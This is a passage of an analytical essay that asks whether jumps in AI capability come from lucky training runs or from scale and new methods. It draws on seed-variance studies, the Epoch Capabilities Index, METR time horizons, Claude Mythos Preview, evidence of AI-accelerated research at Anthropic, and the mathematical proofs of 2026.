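Once a skill has begun to improve, its progress may be much more regular. The S-shaped curves in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* fitted better when the researchers left out about the first 1,500 GPU hours of each run. This is consistent with luck mostly affecting how soon a model starts to succeed, but the curves describe average scores on mathematics problems and weren't designed to test this.

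### Larger models

All these experiments used models thousands of times smaller than the largest current ones. Evidence from larger models is limited because, as *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes, training a large language model repeatedly with different seeds is too expensive. The available evidence suggests that the seed makes little difference to overall scores.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) found that changing only the starting parameters or data order could shift a 1.3-billion-parameter model's benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three training runs of a 3-billion-parameter model with different seeds had average scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5. Their scores on a grammar test varied more, with a spread of 1.6 points.

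For reinforcement learning, the evidence extends to models ten times larger. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated its training on coding problems with three seeds. The standard deviation of the scores was roughly 0.7 to 1 point for a model with 7 billion parameters and at most about 0.5 for one with 32 billion. *MLToolBench* (2026) also used three seeds, to train a 35-billion-parameter model to carry out machine-learning development, which is close to the work AI would have to automate to speed up its own progress. The three runs succeeded on 46.8%, 48.0% and 48.8% of tasks. But they all started from the same model, so the differences between them exclude any luck in pretraining.

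There is at least one exception. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek and found that the seed affected the model's performance more than any change of data or method the researchers tried. But with all three seeds, the model learned to reason entirely in Greek and at about the same length.

Other evidence suggests that larger models vary less. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The larger models diverged earlier in training but became more alike again later, while the smaller ones never converged again. Training settings also matter less at larger sizes. Lourie and colleagues tried random settings and found that 7.9% came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million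 parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

However, three seeds are far too few to rule out rare successes. If 5% of runs acquired a remarkable ability, there would be an 86% chance that none of three runs had it, and still a 60% chance with ten runs. The large-model results do make it unlikely that the seed often decides whether a model does well overall.

No one has shown that a lucky seed can make up for a large shortage of scale. Allen-Zhu gave 1.3-billion-parameter models the birth years of three people, told them that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the other three's birth years. Every model did no better than guessing, whatever its design.

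### Narrow skills and broad abilities

A broad ability could be steady from run to run even if luck decides many of the skills behind it. The Pythia runs acquired repetition at random times, but *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared all fifty and found that, at each model size, accuracy on standard tests hardly depended on the seed. The only two outliers were 410-million-parameter runs in which the loss had spiked during training. On the more difficult tests, no model did better than chance.

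But models with the same score did not give the same answers. By the end of training, agreement between models with different seeds was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the disagreement may come from guessing on questions that none of these small models could answer reliably. Still, the seed seems to have affected which questions a model got right more than how many.

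Luck averages out when a broad ability depends on many independent skills. Suppose there are 100 such skills, and each training run has a 20% chance of acquiring each one. A typical run then acquires 20 skills, give or take 4. The best of 1,000 runs with different seeds has only about 33, so a developer who needs 80 will not get them by trying more seeds.

The result is different if a task needs all of its component skills. With ten independent skills at 20% each, a run acquires all ten about once in ten million times. If a larger model has a 95% chance of acquiring each skill, it acquires all ten with probability 60%, and the chance that at least one of three such runs does so is 94%. So luck can still matter for a demanding task at a model size where it hardly matters for any single skill. But a run that missed would usually have nine of the ten skills, and its developer could identify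 the missing one and train the model further on it.

Skills that share a mechanism are not independent. In the key-and-hammer puzzle, a run that learned to switch tools did so on all nine test problems, including some on which it had almost never tried the second tool. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that the model used one internal mechanism for all nine, although they did not look inside it to check. If the ability to do AI research depended on one such mechanism, a single lucky run could acquire all of it. A research job seems much more likely to involve many different skills, but nobody has measured how much those skills depend on one another.

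### Predicting single skills from smaller models

If developers could predict a skill accurately from smaller models, there would be little room for luck or surprise. The evidence that they can is mixed. Of the 46 tasks that Lourie and colleagues re-examined, 28 did not show a smooth trend. On some of these, scores fell as loss improved, or rose and then fell. Others showed only noise, no trend at all, or a sudden breakthrough.

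Some of that irregularity comes from how researchers run their tests. BoolQ, a question-answering test, showed no trend in one group of models because their losses were too similar, but it did show a trend in a group with a wider range of losses. With only a few runs at each size, differences between seeds could also make a smooth trend look irregular.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got much better predictions. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. For models with the same ratio of data to parameters, accuracy Q followed

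−log Q = A/C^α

where C is training compute and A and α are constants for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, they first adjusted Q to remove the effect of guessing. They fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 on the worst benchmark, a set of school mathematics problems. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a similar error, also about 2 points, across 66 tasks. It trained a neural network to extend a model's past scores, because no single formula fitted every task.

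OpenAI made a longer extrapolation for GPT-4. As Krajewski and colleagues recount, it predicted the model's average performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with as little as a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It also noted that results on individual problems could get worse with scale even as the average improved smoothly.

However, Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. They could therefore predict how a skill would grow only after it had begun to appear. A developer who wants to know when a model will first be able to do something has only chance-level scores to work with.

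## How smoothly the abilities of leading models have risen

Developers can't yet predict when a skill will first appear, so any large run might do much better than they expect. The history of released models shows how often that has happened. If training runs are like rolls of a die, a few models should be far above the trend for no apparent reason, and their successors should usually fall back toward it. If abilities mostly follow inputs, progress should be fairly smooth, with steps only where developers changed their methods or greatly increased their spending.

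### How the two main measures work

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) relies on item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare people who sat different tests. For a related index of mathematics, Epoch AI gives the formula as

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. Software finds the values that best reproduce all the known results at once.

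If a is 1, a model whose ability equals a test's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly. That chance rises to 73%, 88% and 95% for models one, two and three units better. As a model improves, its score therefore rises quickly on a test that matches its level and slowly on one where it already answers nearly every question correctly. The index corrects for this. It can also rank models that took different tests, as long as overlapping results from other models link those tests.

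By convention, the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the size of a point. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI has proper units. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but nobody knows whether a gain from 130 to 140 is as large as one from 150 to 160. The index could therefore rise in a straight line even when there is a sudden jump in what models can do.

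How long a record stands is safer evidence, because it depends only on which model is better. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-4's record stood for almost a year from March 2023. From September 2024 to June 2026, no record lasted longer than three and a half months. If any company made a great leap in that period and released the result, its rivals caught up quickly.

The scores are also imprecise. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That interval spans more than five months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year, so the index can't reliably detect a single model that is two months ahead.

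The other main measure is the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR then ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the time people took. The time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. A model that completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks has a time horizon of two hours, even if it finishes those tasks in minutes.

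OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. The original paper found that the best model's time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A later LessWrong post, also called *METR Time Horizons*, puts the doubling time for models from 2024 and 2025 at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for newer models, because the tasks were becoming too easy for them. With a 3.5-month doubling time, an error of a factor of two equals 3.5 months of progress. The time horizon also varies between kinds of work. It was 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

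Replacing the tasks has made less difference. When METR (2026) re-estimated the abilities of 14 models on a new set of tasks in January 2026, most results were within the margins of error of the earlier estimates.

### The jump to reasoning models

Epoch AI's April 2026 study tested whether progress had been steady since 2023. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, from a single straight line, the slowest-growing, to a hyperbola, the fastest-growing, which rises to infinity at a specific date.

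A curve with more adjustable parts usually fits past data better, so the researchers judged the curves by how well they predicted later results. They fitted each curve to the earlier models, measured its average error over the next six months, then added another model and repeated the test.

For the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, two straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single line predicted best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change.

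Judging by the table of ECI scores, the jump was roughly 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the older rate of 6 points a year. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, a line through the record-setting non-reasoning models is at 132.6, and a line through the reasoning models starts at 137.3.

Since then, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year in nearly a straight line. Up to June 2026, no record-setting model was more than about 1.6 points above that line, which is six weeks of progress. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 in September 2026 is within a point of the line extended to that date.

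However, the sudden jump may partly reflect the choice of curve. On any single measure, several smooth accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that growth in the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before OpenAI's release, and growth in the time horizon by 40% that October. Companies also began using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

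The change doesn't look like luck, whether it was sudden or spread over a few months. It came with a new method, and four other companies released reasoning models within about five months.

GPT-4 may have been a larger jump. It scored about 13 points higher than the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that OpenAI released three months later, and in the following eleven months the record rose by only 0.3 points. At 6 points a year, 13 points is more than two years of progress. But the scores from that period have margins of error of 5 points or more, and the table includes too few earlier models to establish the trend before GPT-4.

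### Claude Mythos Preview

The best test case since then is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for a general release, so in April 2026 it made the model available only to companies that would use it to secure their software. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the model scored 5.8 points above the trend. The trend was rising by 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead.

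According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page explaining the method, Anthropic's version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

Anthropic also calculated how much the trend had steepened. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the jump, gives two of the results. If the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. If it changed with Opus 4.6 in February 2026, growth rose from 15.7 points a year to 67.4. Both increases depend on the same high score from one new model. Progress appears to have nearly doubled in speed when the gain is spread over four and a half months, and to have more than quadrupled when it is spread over two. Because these estimates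 depend so heavily on one model, they are a poor guide to the next one.

In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly test whether a model can exploit a known weakness in software. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

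Outside evaluators had also tested an earlier checkpoint, a copy saved before Anthropic finished the model, and it was about as good as GPT-5.5. Someone who tested that copy would have seen a strong model about three months ahead, and then a stronger one, so the improvement was fast but had an intermediate stage.

The evidence on finding unknown vulnerabilities is weaker. After the release, the number of serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organizations reported rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so part of the rise came from extra searching. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, software that had already been heavily checked, including by other AI tools.

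METR's measurement is consistent with either a large jump or none. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Opus 4.6, two months earlier, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. A rise from 12 to 16 hours is slightly less than two months of progress at the usual rate, while a rise to 55 would be over seven months of progress at that rate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had used Anthropic's index to predict 87 hours, above METR's interval.

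### A lucky run or a larger one

A larger training run could explain the jump. The essay cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new class of models larger than Opus. It also quotes a guess by AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that training took around 10²⁷ FLOP. Vladimir Nesov guessed a lower figure, 3 × 10²⁶, for Claude Fable 5.0, while most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶.

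The trend suggests that gaining 5.8 points takes about 2.9 times as much effective compute, if effective compute grows twelvefold a year while the index rises by 13.6 points, so that each tenfold increase corresponds to 12.6 points. With Epoch AI's estimates of fivefold annual growth in compute and tenfold annual growth in efficiency, it takes about 5.3 times as much. Under either guess about its size, the run would be at least three times as large as those for most Claude models, so size could account for most or all of the gain.

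Anthropic instead attributed the gains it could identify to human research, and said it had interviewed the people involved to confirm that AI had not helped significantly. It would not describe the advance, for fear of helping competitors. Both explanations could be right, since a new model often combines a better method with a larger training run.

Measurement error probably accounts for some of the gain. Anthropic may tune its models to its internal benchmarks more than to public ones, and one attempt to convert the score to the public scale made the jump look smaller. But the cybersecurity index uses many outside tests, and even the low end of its interval is three months ahead.

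Luck is the least convincing explanation. In the experiments with larger models described earlier, changing the random seed moved average scores by a point or two at most, far too little to explain this gain. A lucky result should also be hard to repeat, but three models scored within a point of each other on Epoch AI's public index. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, and Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 in July. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete cyberattacks, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5, in 36.7%.

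Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, was back on the earlier trend. This doesn't show what a second run of Mythos Preview's size would have produced, because Opus 4.7 belonged to a class of models that was probably smaller, and its development must have overlapped with that of Mythos Preview. The return to the trend therefore doesn't establish that Mythos Preview was a lucky roll.

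The apparent size of a jump also depends on the comparison. Fable 5 scored 4.8 points higher than Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released twelve days before. Among Anthropic's public models, that gain amounted to four months of progress. Across the whole industry, Fable 5 beat the April record by 0.8 points and was almost exactly on trend.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

By November, the question was whether Mythos Preview had been a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, where they examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

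Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

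*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could see the spring of 2026 as a single jump, at Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. Anthropic's unreleased models, however, continue along a steeper line. A company that withholds some of its models can therefore make steady internal progress look like a jump to outsiders.

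Part of Anthropic's speed-up may have been catching up. On the public index, its best models gained about 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, and about 22 a year from then until June 2026, 1.7 times as fast. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, its best model in September 2025, was 5 points below the line for the industry's record-setting models. The industry's normal progress would account for about 10 of the 15.5 points Anthropic gained by June, and the rest closed that gap. METR suggested that the figure across all developers might also be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

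An overall trend can accelerate even if no individual company speeds up. For example, Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the total grows faster.

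AI's contribution to research is hard to separate from other factors. In an informal poll on Mythos Preview, 130 of Anthropic's technical staff estimated, on average, that it made them about four times as productive as they were without AI. Anthropic calculated that doubling its overall progress would take roughly ten times that gain, because experiments also need compute. But Greenblatt thought a fourfold gain would speed up progress by about 1.75 times.

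If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, Anthropic's calculation implies that a fourfold productivity gain makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI contribution METR estimated in November amounts to a speedup of about 1.7 times. Staff would have to be about 17 times as productive to produce that speedup under Anthropic's calculation, which seems implausible so soon, but a little under four times as productive under Greenblatt's. METR's estimate therefore fits Greenblatt's view better. Yet Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by no more than 1.3 times in 2026, which shows that even an acceleration without an obvious jump can surprise people who study it closely.

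The public can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's conclusions about speed also concern tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they may not apply to more complex work.

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and greater organizational investment. One would expect such a gain from a bigger effort. However, in an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building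 its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

METR updated its time-horizon measurements on 20 November, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were rising fast but had become harder to measure. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

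If choosing a good research direction depends on the same kind of judgement, automating AI research may require an ability that these indexes barely measure. Their smooth trends would then be little help in predicting when AI will gain that ability.

### The mathematical proofs of 2026

Mathematics seems to offer the clearest case of a sudden breakthrough. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years.

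A smooth rise in ability can produce a run like this. Suppose there are 4,000 open problems whose difficulty follows a bell curve, and a model solves every problem up to its own level. Suppose also that its level starts three standard deviations below the average difficulty and rises by one standard deviation a year.

| Model's level, relative to the average difficulty | Problems solved so far |
|---|---|
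| 3 standard deviations below | 5 |
| 2 below | 91 |
| 1 below | 635 |
| Equal to it | 2,000 |

Ability rises by the same amount from each row to the next, but the number of solved problems grows 17-fold and then 7-fold. Someone who counted solved problems would see almost no progress for a long time and then a rapid increase. Scores on easier questions would show the model's steady progress earlier.

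The figures for OpenAI's unreleased model are consistent with this. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. In October the company posted solutions or progress on 372 of them, about 9%. If the difficulty of the 4,000 problems follows a bell curve, a further improvement of half a standard deviation would more than double that number.

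Repeated attempts make the threshold sharper. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours. If 10,000 agents work independently and each has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1%. If a slightly better model raises each agent's chance to one in 100,000, the total is 9.5%, and at one in 10,000 it is 63%. Real agents share ideas and make the same mistakes, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows how a gain too small to notice in a single attempt can decide whether a large group succeeds.

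All of those attempts used models that OpenAI had already trained, so any luck the agents needed was in the search for the proof, not in training. The record in mathematics therefore doesn't show that training is like rolling dice. Lucky training is also a poor explanation for solving hundreds of different problems, or for models from two companies producing major results within months of each other.

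People also contributed. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until near the end, when, as Alpöge put it, Claude pulled far ahead. A capable person choosing the direction can help a model find a proof it might not have found alone, so the date of a famous proof only roughly shows when models gained the underlying ability.

The proofs have nevertheless changed forecasts. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), Dwarkesh Patel wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He gave the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason.

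Mathematics shows that AI can go from helping with a field to solving its most famous problems within a year. It is weaker evidence about when other fields will follow, because a computer can check a proof but not whether a new AI research programme is worth a year's work. METR's tests of judgement suggest that models are still much worse at such questions.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project shortened their AI forecasts that month for a different reason, METR's evidence from AI development itself. All of them now thought that a system more useful to a company than its entire human research staff would likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. In August, the member who expected the fastest progress had given even odds that such a system would arrive before 2029. METR's evidence is more relevant to AI research than mathematics is, but it depends on a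 single company and on data that outsiders mostly can't see.

### How large the jumps were

The most recent jumps amount to months of progress, though GPT-4's may have been worth years.

| Model | Measure | Distance ahead of the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
| First reasoning models, September 2024 | ECI | about 9 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic's version of the ECI | about 5 months |
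| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | 7 months (3 to 13) |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | 3 months (1 to 5) |
| Furthest any record-setting model was above the reasoning-model line, to June 2026 | ECI | about 6 weeks |

The best evidence for gradual gains is the nearly straight line on the public index since late 2024, and the steady rise on DeepMind's internal index also supports this view. Anthropic's faster pace is a change in slope, which may or may not have begun with a jump. The best evidence for jumps is the arrival of reasoning models, and the second best is Mythos Preview's cybersecurity score. A new method or a larger training run is the likely cause in both cases, and other models soon reached a similar level. These measurements can be explained without a lucky training run, although they are too imprecise to rule out small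 effects of luck.

Being a few months ahead of the trend can still matter a great deal when AI is close to taking over a new kind of work. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, so a model six months ahead of the trend in February could have caused that whole increase in one release.
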